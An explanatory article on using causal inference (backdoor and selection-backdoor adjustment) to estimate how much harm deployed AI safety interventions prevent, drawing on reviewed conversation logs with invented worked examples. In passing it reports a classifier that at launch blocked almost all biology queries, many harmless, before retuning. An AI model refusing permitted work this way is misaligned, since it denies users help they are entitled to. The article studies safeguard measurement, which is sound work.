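# Estimating the effect of a deployed AI safety intervention from reviewed logs with feedback: what backdoor and selection-backdoor adjustment can identify

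## What the logs record and what the company wants to know

Companies that run AI chat systems use safety interventions, which are measures such as a filter, a warning or a stricter instruction to the model that the system applies to only some conversations in order to prevent harm. How much harm an intervention prevents is a causal question. Often the company has only its logs to answer it with, because it applied the intervention to the conversations that worried it and ran no experiment. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies when a causal question can be answered from such records and when it can't be, even with an unlimited number of them.

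In one current intervention, Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its model Claude Fable 5. These smaller AI systems each look for one kind of request or output, and when the biology classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would catch many harmless ones. It later retuned the classifier, which cut these fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder measure called "response steering". If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system adds instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads along with the user's message.

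The 85% measures how often an intervention fires. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports test results for an update that makes ChatGPT more cautious when earlier messages point to risk. Safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. OpenAI built these tests to be hard. None of these figures measures the harm prevented in live traffic, and neither company presents them that way.

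### One conversation through the system

Suppose a user asks for help with a program that might be malware. Before the model replies, an automatic system scores how risky the request looks, as it does for all traffic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. The risk level is Z, with Z=1 for high and Z=0 for low.

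The system then applies the intervention (X=1) or leaves it off (X=0). This decision depends mostly on the score, but perhaps not entirely, since thresholds change and account history may also affect it. Then the model replies.

After the model replies, the conversation may be flagged, and a person may then review it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff who assess the flagged ones in context and dismiss or escalate them. OpenAI's page on its moderation practice, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, lists user reports alongside automated detection. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a further signal added by Anthropic, in which Claude rates the safety of the conversation right after each response and gives it a priority score for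 human review. Because Claude does this after responding, the chance of review can depend on what the response contained.

The review indicator S is 1 if somebody reviewed the conversation and 0 otherwise. Most conversations have S=0 because there are far too many for people to read. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a case involving 133 million exchanges with contractors, which are only one part of Anthropic's traffic.

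The reviewer gives each reviewed conversation a harm label, Y, with Y=1 if they judge that it led to the harmful outcome. We can think of every conversation as having a Y, the label a reviewer would give after reading it, but the log records Y only for reviewed conversations. Z and X are unselected data, meaning the company has them for all traffic.

An intervention can change both the user's next request and the next treatment. After a fallback on Opus 5, the user sees a notice and can edit the message and try again, and the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. Refusals can also change what users do next. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of chatbots, found that users escalate or stop interacting when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word. Some logs end too early to measure such reactions. *RAW* (2026), a method for measuring the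 effects of refusals from chat logs, excludes o1-mini because all of its logged conversations in the dataset end at the second turn, which leaves users' re-engagement undefined.

### The target quantity

The company wants to compare two policies over the same traffic, one with the intervention on for every conversation and one with it off for every conversation. In causal notation, it wants to compare P(Y | do(X=1)) with P(Y | do(X=0)).

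Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, in *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases*, start from a structural causal model, in which each variable has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and unobserved factors. The operation do(X=1) replaces the function for X with the constant 1 and leaves the other functions unchanged. In the deployed system, that means overriding the rule that decides who gets the intervention and applying it in every conversation, while users, requests and model stay as they were. By contrast, P(Y | X=1) is the distribution of harm in the conversations where the rule applied the intervention. The difference between P(Y | do(x)) and P(Y | x) is confounding bias.

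This example uses invented figures to illustrate the target. A tenth of requests are high-risk, so P(Z=1)=0.1. The system applies the intervention to 80% of high-risk requests and 20% of low-risk ones. The harm rates are as follows.

| Risk level | Share of traffic | Intervention applied | Harm rate without it | Harm rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (Z=1) | 0.1 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Low (Z=0) | 0.9 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

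To begin with, each conversation is a single request and reply, and nothing except Z influences both the treatment and the harm. The harm rates are far higher than a company would tolerate, which keeps the arithmetic readable.

Because we invented the example, we know the true effect that a valid method must recover from the company's logs. Suppose there are 100,000 conversations, of which 10,000 are high-risk. If the intervention is off for all of them, 4,000 high-risk and 1,800 low-risk conversations lead to harm, or 5,800 in total. If it is on for all of them, 2,000 high-risk and 900 low-risk conversations lead to harm, or 2,900 in total. So P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.058 and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.029, and the intervention lowers the harm rate by 2.9 percentage points.

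The effect among reviewed conversations is a different quantity from the effect over all traffic. If reviewers read only high-risk conversations, the intervention lowers the harm rate in that group from 40% to 20%, about seven times the drop over all traffic. A company that reported those 20 points as the overall benefit of its intervention would greatly overstate it, even though every label was correct. The proportional reduction is one half in both cases, but only because the invented intervention halves harm at each risk level, which a real one may not do. If the reply influences review, the intervention also changes which conversations reviewers read, so "the effect among reviewed conversations" no longer refers to one fixed set.

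Three problems make it hard to estimate the 2.9 points from the logs. The first is targeting. The system applies the intervention mostly where harm was already likely, so treated conversations could look worse than untreated ones even if the intervention helps. The second is review, since harm labels exist only for conversations that somebody chose to read. The third is feedback, because a reply changes what the user asks next, and therefore the risk, treatment and harm in later turns.

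### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The example has three arrows: Z → X, because the risk score influences the intervention; Z → Y, because risky requests more often end in harm; and X → Y, the effect the company wants to estimate. The graph includes no other common cause of X and Y, so the analyst is claiming that none exists. That claim is false if the intervention also depends on an account's history, which predicts harm beyond what the score captures.

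A path is any route along the arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path can produce an association between the variables at its ends, even if it has nothing to do with the effect of X on Y. Whether a path produces an association depends on how the arrows meet at each variable in between and on which variables the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a given value.

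In a chain, the arrows all run in one direction, as in intervention → reply → harm, and association passes along them until the analyst conditions on the middle variable. If a stricter instruction works only by changing the reply, then among conversations with the same risk level and identical replies, knowing whether the instruction was there does not help predict harm.

A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in X ← Z → Y. It also transmits association until the analyst conditions on the middle variable. For example, higher risk leads to both more intervention and more harm, so intervention and harm are associated even if neither affects the other. Backdoor adjustment removes this source of association by comparing requests of the same risk level. It is called "backdoor" because the path enters X through an arrow pointing into X.

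Conditioning has the opposite effect at a collider, a variable at which two arrows meet, as in automatic flag → review ← user report. Association does not pass through a collider unless the analyst conditions on it or on something it causes. Suppose flags and user reports each occur in 10% of conversations, independently of each other, and reviewers read every conversation that has at least one of the two and no others. Every reviewed conversation without a flag then has a report, while only 10% of those with a flag do. Selecting conversations for review this way creates a strong negative association between flags and reports that is absent from the full traffic.

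The d-separation rule combines these cases. A set of variables C blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in C, or a collider that is not in C and has no descendants in C. (The descendants of a variable are everything it influences, directly or through others.) If C blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given C in every distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, the independence fails in at least one distribution that fits the graph, as *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) notes for one of its examples. The independence may still hold in other distributions by numerical coincidence, but the graph alone does not justify assuming it.

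### The review node

Bareinboim and colleagues add a node, S, to the graph to represent whether a record enters the dataset, with arrows into S from whatever influences entry. For the company's logs, S indicates whether a conversation was reviewed. An analyst who computes harm rates from the labels works with P(X, Z, Y | S=1), the distribution among reviewed conversations. The analyst cannot avoid conditioning on S=1, because the labels for S=0 are missing.

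How much trouble this causes depends on the arrows into S. If both the intervention and the harm influence review, S is a collider between X and Y, and conditioning on it creates an association between them that is not part of the intervention's effect. Trouble can arise even when only harm influences review. Bareinboim and colleagues call Y a "virtual collider" because both X and unseen factors, which the diagram usually omits, cause it, and S is a descendant of Y. In the malware case, one unseen factor might be the user's persistence. If harmful conversations are more likely to reach a reviewer, the treated conversations that do will include an unusually large share of very persistent users, since it took more persistence to produce harm despite the intervention. Persistence and treatment are therefore associated among the reviewed conversations, even though they may have been unrelated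 in the traffic as a whole.

Assigning the intervention by coin toss would remove the confounding but not this selection bias, because it would delete the arrow Z → X and leave the arrows into S. Collecting more conversations under the same review rule wouldn't remove the selection bias either. Bareinboim and colleagues add that selection bias can rarely be detected from the data, so analysts have to draw the arrows into S from knowledge of how conversations reach reviewers. Because an AI company writes its own routing rules, it is better placed to do this than most researchers, who can only guess why some people answer a survey, but user reports and reviewers' discretion are harder to specify.

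### Identification and estimation

An effect is identified if the assumed causal graph and an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine it. Under the formal test in Bareinboim and colleagues, an effect is identified if every pair of models that fit the graph and imply the same distribution for the available data also imply the same effect. A single pair that implies the same distribution but different effects is enough to show that the effect is not identified.

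Such a pair is easy to build when reviewers read only high-risk conversations. One world has the harm rates in the table. In the other, the intervention has no effect on low-risk conversations, where the harm rate is 0.02 with or without it. The two companies' logs would be identical, because the worlds differ only in conversations that nobody labelled, but the intervention lowers the harm rate by 2.9 percentage points in the first world and 2.0 in the second.

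Once an effect is known to be identified, it still has to be estimated accurately from a limited sample. Correa and colleagues treat estimation as a separate step with its own difficulties. These can be severe for rare harms. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had a model grade the replies in about 100,000 conversations for undesirable behaviour. In a sample of that size, one case corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and the true rate has to be roughly 0.003% before there is a 95% chance of seeing even one. A larger sample would make rare harms easier to detect, but it would not help distinguish the two invented worlds. Calculations with the invented figures therefore use exact proportions, as if traffic were unlimited, so that any error comes from the method and not from chance.

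## Adjusting for risk when every conversation is labelled

Suppose for now that reviewers label every conversation and that each conversation is still a single request and reply. Then only targeting distorts the comparison, but it is enough to reverse the result.

Of the example's 100,000 conversations, the system applies the intervention to 26,000, of which 8,000 are high-risk and 18,000 low-risk. At the harm rates in the table, 1,600 of these high-risk conversations and 180 of the low-risk ones lead to harm, an overall rate of 6.8%. Of the 74,000 untreated conversations, 2,000 are high-risk and 72,000 low-risk, and 800 and 1,440 of them respectively lead to harm, an overall rate of 3.0%. The intervention halves the harm rate at both risk levels, but an analyst who compared only the overall rates would conclude that it more than doubles harm. High-risk conversations make up 31% of the treated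 group and under 3% of the untreated group, and this difference outweighs the intervention's benefit.

Real logs show the same distortion. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a router that sends harder queries to a larger model makes that model look worse than it is. *RAW* measured a different outcome, whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply. Among risky requests to one model, Koala-13b, users continued 21 percentage points less often after a refusal than after an answer. Comparing similar requests shrank the gap to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most refusals were of risky requests, and people who send those tend to leave early whatever the model replies.

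### The backdoor criterion and the adjustment formula

Correa and colleagues give the standard test for whether adjusting for Z removes confounding. Z satisfies the backdoor criterion for the effect of X on Y if

1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X.

Both conditions hold in the example. The system scores the request before it decides on the intervention, so X cannot influence Z. The only path with an arrow into X is the fork X ← Z → Y, which Z blocks.

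If the criterion holds, the effect follows from the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

To derive it, start by splitting the harm rate under the intervention by risk level, which is always legitimate:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

Both terms on the right still contain do(x), and each condition removes it from one of them. By condition 1, X does not influence Z, so setting X leaves the distribution of Z unchanged and P(z | do(x)) = P(z). Condition 2 lets us replace P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z). Among requests of the same risk level no backdoor path is open, so any remaining association between X and Y is the effect of X, and Y has the same distribution whether we observe X=x or set it. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) describes how to check on the graph that no backdoor path is open. We delete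 every arrow that leaves X, so that any association left between X and Y cannot be causal, and see whether Z d-separates them.

The raw comparison uses almost the same formula. By ordinary probability, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), so the two differ only in their weights. The raw rate weights each risk level by how common it is among conversations with that treatment, and the adjusted rate by how common it is in all traffic. In the example the adjusted rates are

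- with the intervention, 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029
- without it, 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058

These are the true values, and the analyst can compute them from the logs without running an experiment.

### When no comparable untreated cases exist

The formula needs a harm rate for both treated and untreated conversations at every risk level. P(X=1 | Z=z) must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every z that occurs, a requirement called positivity, or overlap. Many safety filters violate it by design because they fire on every request above a threshold and on none below.

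If the filter in the example works this way, the logs show a harm rate of 20% for high-risk requests, all treated, and 2% for low-risk requests, all untreated. They contain no high-risk requests without the filter and no low-risk requests with it, so the harm rate in each of those groups could be anything from 0 to 100%. The filter could therefore lower the overall harm rate by as much as 9.8 percentage points or raise it by as much as 90.2. Assuming that the filter never causes harm narrows the range to a reduction of between 0 and 9.8 points, so the filter may still have no effect. Even unlimited data would not narrow these ranges, although Z captures all the confounding.

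Near-violations leave the effect identified but make it hard to estimate precisely. If the system treated 99% of high-risk requests, the 100 untreated ones would have to represent all 10,000. The true harm rate without the intervention is 5.8%, and chance variation in those 100 requests alone would give its estimate a standard error of about half a percentage point.

*RAW* had this problem with Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky requests. Nearly half of the risky requests had an estimated refusal probability above 0.9. Even with 1,608 refusals in the log, the confidence interval for their effect was 23 points wide. The estimate was also unstable. Before adjustment, refused users continued 16 points less often. Adjusting on the full sample widened the gap to 24.5 points, while adjusting on only the requests with a refusal probability between 0.1 and 0.9 gave 18. When few answered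 requests resemble the refused ones, the statistical model has to extrapolate from less similar requests, and here it seems to have overcorrected. Unfortunately, operators of the strictest models may be the ones who most want this estimate.

Dropping requests with extreme probabilities, as in that last estimate, is a reasonable precaution, but the result then describes only borderline requests. A company that wants to estimate the total harm prevented also needs to know the effect on requests its system almost always treats. Regression discontinuity has a similar limit because it compares requests just above and just below a threshold.

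### Intent that the score misses

Positivity requires some high-risk requests to go untreated, so an analyst who finds such requests in the logs should ask why the system didn't treat them. They make a fair comparison group if the reason was chance, but adjusting for Z isn't enough if the reason was some factor outside Z that also predicts harm.

A risk score Z never captures everything about a user's intent U, but that alone does not bias an estimate that adjusts for Z. If intent affects both the score and the harm Y, and the system decides on the intervention X using only the score and chance, then the backdoor path through intent is X ← Z ← U → Y, and adjusting for Z blocks it. If the decision also depends on information about intent that is not in Z, such as the account's history, that adds the path X ← U → Y, which adjusting for Z does not block.

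Suppose half of the high-risk requests in the example come from users with harmful intent, and the system partly detects that intent from the users' history.

| Intent (high-risk requests only) | Conversations | Intervention applied | Harm rate without it | Harm rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5,000 | 95% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

As before, the system treats 80% of high-risk requests, and the intervention would cut their harm rate from 40% to 20%. But the harm rate in the logs is now 22.8% for treated high-risk requests and 17.5% for untreated ones, because only an eighth of the untreated ones come from users with harmful intent. Adjusting for Z gives overall harm rates of 3.2% with the intervention and 3.6% without it, an estimated benefit of about 0.4 percentage points. The true benefit is 2.9 percentage points.

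Nothing in the logs would reveal the error. An analyst can, however, calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. *RAW* reports this for each model, and for six of the 13 it could estimate precisely, the factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between otherwise similar requests. This is only limited reassurance, because harmful intent multiplies the odds of treatment by about ten in the invented example. A company that lets account history influence its filter could plausibly have a hidden factor that strong, and it should include that history in Z if it can.

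Errors in the score cause the same problem if the analyst adjusts for a score other than the one the system used. Suppose the company re-scores old traffic with a new classifier that labels a fifth of high-risk requests as low-risk and makes no other errors. The recorded low-risk group then contains some high-risk requests, which the system mostly treated. Adjustment gives 3.9% with the intervention and 5.2% without it, so the estimated benefit falls from 2.9 points to 1.3. The company can avoid this by logging the exact score when the system makes each decision, which is much easier than building a perfect classifier.

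It is unclear how often logged information is sufficient in practice. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for backdoor adjustment when a system routes queries between models. Adjustment is harder when users choose the model themselves. For example, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) note in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a developer's familiarity with the code may affect both which coding assistant they use and whether its patch works. They supplement the logs with a small randomized experiment and a simulator. With safety interventions, the company makes the choice, so it can at least find out what information its system used.

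### Adjusting for something the intervention changed

Adjusting for the tone of the reply violates condition 1 of the criterion, because a stricter instruction changes the tone. Analysts are often tempted to adjust for tone and whatever else the logs contain.

Adjustment therefore removes part of the effect. If the instruction halves harm only by making replies more cautious, an analyst who adjusts for caution will estimate an effect of zero.

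Adjusting for tone can also create an apparent effect where none exists, because tone is a collider if both the instruction and the user influence it. Suppose the company assigns an instruction by coin toss, and neither the instruction nor the tone affects harm. Half of the users push hard for a permissive answer, and their conversations lead to harm 10% of the time, compared with 2% for other users. The instruction makes every reply cautious, while without it only users who don't push get cautious replies. Among conversations with a cautious reply, the harm rate is then 6% with the instruction and 2% without it. The instruction appears to triple harm even though it was randomly assigned and has no effect.

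Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, describe how this happens in chatbot experiments. In their imagined study, a therapist and an internet troll are both randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist steers the conversation back towards civility, while the troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. The rudeness of the conversation therefore depends on who took part, and random assignment identifies the effect of assigning the rude chatbot but not the effect of the rudeness.

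In safety logs, the most likely way to make this mistake is to use the wrong risk score. A score computed after the reply, such as Claude's safety rating of its own conversations, reflects the intervention as well as the request. It is tempting to use because it may well predict harm better than the earlier score.

Choosing only variables measured before the intervention is a good rule, but it isn't quite the backdoor criterion. Correa and colleagues note that adjusting for some descendants of X does no harm. Hünermund and Bareinboim give an example of a variable that shares one unmeasured cause with X and another with Y. This variable is a collider, so adjusting for it adds bias even if it precedes the intervention.

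### Labels that are wrong more often when the intervention is visible

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. Now suppose reviewers catch a share s of harmful conversations and wrongly flag a share f of harmless ones. If the true harm rate is p, the recorded rate is f + (s − f)p. When s and f are the same with and without the intervention, the recorded effect is the true effect multiplied by s − f. With s = 0.9 and f = 0, the company would estimate an effect of 2.6 points instead of 2.9, but with the right sign.

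Reviewers can often see the intervention, however, and a warning or refusal may change how they read the rest of the conversation. If a warning makes the problem look resolved, they might catch only 60% of harmful conversations that contain one, compared with 90% of those that don't. An intervention that did nothing would then appear to cut the harm rate by a third, from 5.2% to 3.5%. Reviewers could also take the warning as a sign of danger. If they wrongly flag 3% of harmless treated conversations, while still catching 90% of harmful ones in both groups, the effective intervention in the example would appear to raise the harm rate from 5.2% to 5.5%. This small error can hide the whole benefit because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by more than thirty to one.

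Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether labels are good enough. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0, measured as a regression coefficient. An annotator who flipped 15% of labels at random gave an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was more accurate, at 93.6%, but missed a quarter of the side effects in treated patients and hardly any in untreated patients. This gave a worse estimate, 0.37. When the misses were concentrated among untreated patients instead, the estimate rose to 1.43.

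*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) provides direct evidence that AI judges make errors of this kind. The researchers took answers to safety-related prompts, added an apology to the start of a copy of each, and asked 11 language models which version was safer. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the apology, and most of the others leaned the same way, although Command R leaned against it and Command R Plus was nearly neutral. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. These judges are now old, and the study did not test whether human reviewers share the bias. Still, refusals often begin with an apology, so a company that uses an AI judge to measure the effect of refusals should run this test on it first.

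The record of X can be wrong too. A company knows when it switched on a filter, but it has to infer from the text whether a reply was a refusal, and the two AI judges in *RAW* disagreed on 11% of first replies. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how such errors can bias an estimate, using a model that labelled job postings as remote or not. Its "remote" labels passed a precision check, but it tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. A blind audit of postings from both labelled groups fixed this, whereas adding more postings would not have.

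### What free text adds

Very different requests can have similar scores. When *RAW* matched requests on a moderation score alone, it paired a refused request for code to destroy the world with an exam question about a facial nerve, because both scored about 0.012. The obvious remedy is to adjust for the text itself. In practice this means adjusting for its embedding, a list of numbers a model computes to represent it.

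An embedding may leave out the features of the text that drive the confounding. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) shows that the embedding must recover those features and needs at least as many dimensions as they do. A general-purpose embedding might represent the user's intent badly even if it represents the topic of the request very well.

A richer embedding reduces this risk but weakens positivity. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden factor, with good overlap between treated and untreated cases. They estimated the probability of treatment from many noisy stand-ins for that factor, much as an analyst would estimate it from words. As they added stand-ins, more of the estimated probabilities fell close to 0 or 1. The effect was still identified in principle, but the estimates became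 unstable.

The problem is worse if the text contains the intervention. An embedding of the whole transcript will include the added warning or the wording of the refusal, so it can reveal X almost perfectly. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) proves a limit on the overlap that remains. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve when it predicts X from the embedding. Then at most a share R/α of conversations can have a treatment probability between α and 1 − α, because for those conversations even the best classifier is wrong with probability at least α. For example, if a classifier can predict the intervention from the embedding with 1% error, at most 10% of conversations have a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

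Neubrander and colleagues suggest masking the words that define the treatment before computing the representation. For a safety intervention, it is usually simpler to embed only the text the system had when it made its decision, which excludes both the intervention and the reply. Doing so doesn't restore overlap if the filter follows a fixed rule, because a good enough embedding of the request will predict the filter's decision.

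The analyst therefore has to trade detail against overlap. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) gives a formula for this trade-off in a related problem, estimating the effect of one feature of a text on its readers. The bias from whatever the representation omits is at most σ × ν × C_Y × C_D, where σ measures how badly the analyst's model predicts the outcome and ν grows as treatment probabilities approach 0 or 1. A more detailed embedding usually lowers σ and raises ν. C_Y and C_D describe how strongly the omitted information relates to the outcome and the treatment, respectively. The analyst can estimate σ and ν from the data but has to choose C_Y and C_D by judgement.

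## Adjusting when only reviewed conversations are labelled

In practice reviewers label only the conversations they read, and they mostly read risky ones. Suppose they read 50% of high-risk conversations and 1% of low-risk ones, choosing at random within each risk level. A tenth of the example's 100,000 conversations are high-risk, so reviewers read 5,000 high-risk conversations and 900 low-risk ones, which makes the reviewed set 85% high-risk.

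Within each risk level, the reviewed conversations are a random sample, so their harm rates match those in the table. An analyst who applies backdoor adjustment inside the reviewed set therefore removes the confounding, but averages over the wrong mix of risk levels:

- with the intervention, 0.847 × 0.20 + 0.153 × 0.01 = 0.171
- without it, 0.847 × 0.40 + 0.153 × 0.02 = 0.342

The estimated effect is −17.1 percentage points, and the true effect is −2.9. The analyst can correct the estimate by replacing only the weights. The system scores all traffic, so the company knows the true shares are 0.1 and 0.9. With those weights, the harm rates are again 0.029 and 0.058.

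The harm rate among reviewed conversations is 19.2% with the intervention and 24.1% without it. This unadjusted difference of −4.9 percentage points is closer to the true effect than the estimate adjusted within the reviewed set, because two errors happen to offset each other with these figures. Targeting makes the intervention look worse than it is, while the surplus of risky conversations makes it look better.

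The −17.1 points are the effect among the reviewed conversations. Mathur and Shpitser (2024) distinguish this from the effect in the whole population in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias in general-population and selected-sample*. If the company had assigned the intervention by coin toss and chosen conversations for review by risk, a simple comparison of reviewed conversations would also give −17.1. Experimenters with selected data may therefore need unselected data too, and *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) proposes an algorithm that uses the causal graph to determine which variables to measure.

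### The selection-backdoor criterion

Bareinboim and colleagues give conditions under which changing the weights is enough. They write M for the variables recorded in the selected data and T for those recorded in the whole population. For the company, M is what it has for reviewed conversations and T is what it has for all traffic. They also split the adjustment set Z into Z⁺, the variables that X does not influence, and Z⁻, the variables that it does. Z satisfies the selection-backdoor criterion if

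1. Z⁺ blocks all backdoor paths from X to Y;
2. X and Z⁺ block all paths between Z⁻ and Y, written (Z⁻ ⊥⊥ Y | X, Z⁺);
3. X and Z block all paths between S and Y, written (Y ⊥⊥ S | X, Z);
4. M contains X, Y and Z, and T contains Z.

The symbol ⊥⊥ means "is independent of", and the variables after the bar are the ones we condition on. If all four conditions hold, the effect follows from the selection-backdoor adjustment formula:

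P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z)

Condition 1 is the usual requirement about confounding. Condition 2 lets the analyst include a variable that the intervention changed, but only if that variable has no remaining association with harm. Condition 3 is new and applies to the review process. Reviewed conversations must be neither more nor less harmful than unreviewed ones with the same risk level and treatment. Condition 4 lists the data the company needs.

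In the example, Z⁺ is the risk level and Z⁻ is empty, so condition 2 holds trivially. Condition 3 holds because review depends only on risk and chance, so every path from S to Y starts with S ← Z, and Z blocks it. Condition 3 would still hold if reviewers also read treated conversations more often than untreated ones, because the formula compares harm rates within each treatment group. It generally fails if harm triggers review, for instance through user reports.

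The formula also requires a stricter form of positivity than before. Reviewers must have read both treated and untreated conversations at every risk level that occurs in the traffic. A company whose reviewers never open low-risk conversations cannot use the formula, however many high-risk ones they read.

To estimate the effect, the company does not need to know which unreviewed conversations received the intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that X can be missing from T, because the weights P(z) do not involve it. Recovering the plain harm rate among treated conversations, P(y | x), takes more data, because their method needs P(z | x) in all traffic, and so a record of X for every conversation.

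### Proof of the formula

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference (Supplemental Material)* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proves the formula with the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule applies only if a particular d-separation holds in a version of the graph with some arrows deleted.

1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z⁺ P(y | x, z⁺) P(z⁺). This is ordinary backdoor adjustment for Z⁺. It is valid because X does not influence Z⁺, by definition, and Z⁺ blocks all backdoor paths, by condition 1.
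2. = Σ_z⁺,z⁻ P(y | x, z⁺) P(z⁺, z⁻). Adding up P(z⁺, z⁻) over all values of z⁻ gives P(z⁺), so the total is the same.
3. = Σ_z⁺,z⁻ P(y | x, z⁺, z⁻) P(z⁺, z⁻). By condition 2, Z⁻ carries no further information about Y once we know X and Z⁺, so we can condition on it.
4. = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z). By condition 3, neither does S once we know X and Z.

Condition 4 then ensures that the company can compute both terms, the harm rates from reviewed conversations and the weights from all traffic. If Z⁻ is empty, as in the example, steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary, and selection adds only one line to the backdoor derivation.

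### Three graphs that test the criterion

Bareinboim and colleagues use three small graphs to show how selection changes which variables to adjust for. Each graph has a counterpart in a company's logs.

In one graph, X and Y have no common cause, and a variable W, together with X, separates S from Y. Adjusting for W is still wrong, because the intervention influences W and W remains associated with Y. Suppose the company assigns a stricter instruction by coin toss, and a classifier then marks each reply as detailed or not. The instruction cuts the share of detailed replies from 20% to 10%. With or without the instruction, 25% of detailed replies and 1% of other replies lead to harm. The true harm rates are therefore 3.4% with the instruction and 5.8% without it. If reviewers choose conversations only by the classifier's mark, the mark satisfies condition 3 but violates condition 2. The formula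 gives a harm rate of 4.6% in both groups, and so an effect of zero, because it averages both groups over the same mix of replies and the instruction reduces harm only by changing that mix.

In another graph, adjusting for either of two variables would remove the confounding if every case were in the data, but only one of them also separates S from Y. This could easily happen if a company keeps both a coarse and a fine risk level. Suppose the system treats all high-risk requests alike, but a fifth of them are severe, with a harm rate of 80% without the intervention and 40% with it. The rest are moderate, with rates of 30% and 15%. The averages for high-risk requests are still 40% and 20%, so with every conversation labelled, adjusting for either level gives −2.9 points. Now suppose reviewers read 90% of severe conversations and 40% of moderate ones, which is still half of all high-risk conversations.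 Severe cases then make up 36% of the high-risk reviews, and adjusting for the coarse level gives −3.3 points, while adjusting for the fine level still gives −2.9. The company therefore has to log the score that its review queue used, even if the filter used only a cruder one.

In the last graph, the criterion fails even though the effect is recoverable, and weighting by all traffic is a mistake. *Causal Effect Identification by Adjustment under Confounding and Selection Biases* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2017) explains the difficulty with a similar graph, in which the analyst has to adjust for a variable to remove confounding, but doing so opens a path between Y and S. Suppose a tenth of consumer users and a tenth of business users have harmful intent. The harm rates are those of the original example, with harmful intent in place of high risk. The score identifies intent perfectly in consumer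 accounts but also marks a third of harmless business requests as high-risk, perhaps because of their technical vocabulary. Reviewers read a random sample of consumer conversations and no business ones.

The score is now a collider, because both intent and account type influence it. Adjusting for it removes the confounding between intervention and harm, but it also makes account type, and therefore review, informative about intent, so condition 3 fails. The selection-backdoor formula weights by the score's distribution in all traffic, where 25% of requests have a high score, and gives an effect of −5.8 points, twice the true effect. If the company set the intervention for everyone, the score would no longer affect anything, and harm would be just as common in consumer accounts as in business accounts. So P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), S=1), and adjusting entirely within the reviewed conversations,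 where 10% have a high score, gives the correct effect of −2.9 points.

Correa and Bareinboim also give a graph in which condition 2 fails but the selection-backdoor formula is still correct. The criterion is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and adjustment may still be possible when it fails.

### Complete criteria for adjustment

Correa and colleagues give complete criteria for adjustment, meaning that an adjustment formula gives the true effect in every model that fits the graph if and only if the matching criterion holds. Under every criterion, the adjustment set must exclude variables that lie on a causal path from X to Y and anything those variables influence. The other requirements depend on which unselected data are available.

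**No unselected data.** The formula uses only reviewed conversations:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z | S=1)

This adjustment is valid if Z and S together block all non-causal paths between X and Y, and S is independent of Y once we set X. If the intervention influences review, there must also be no confounding between X and Y. The company needs to record X, Y and Z only for reviewed conversations. The example with consumer and business accounts meets these conditions, but ordinary risk-driven review doesn't.

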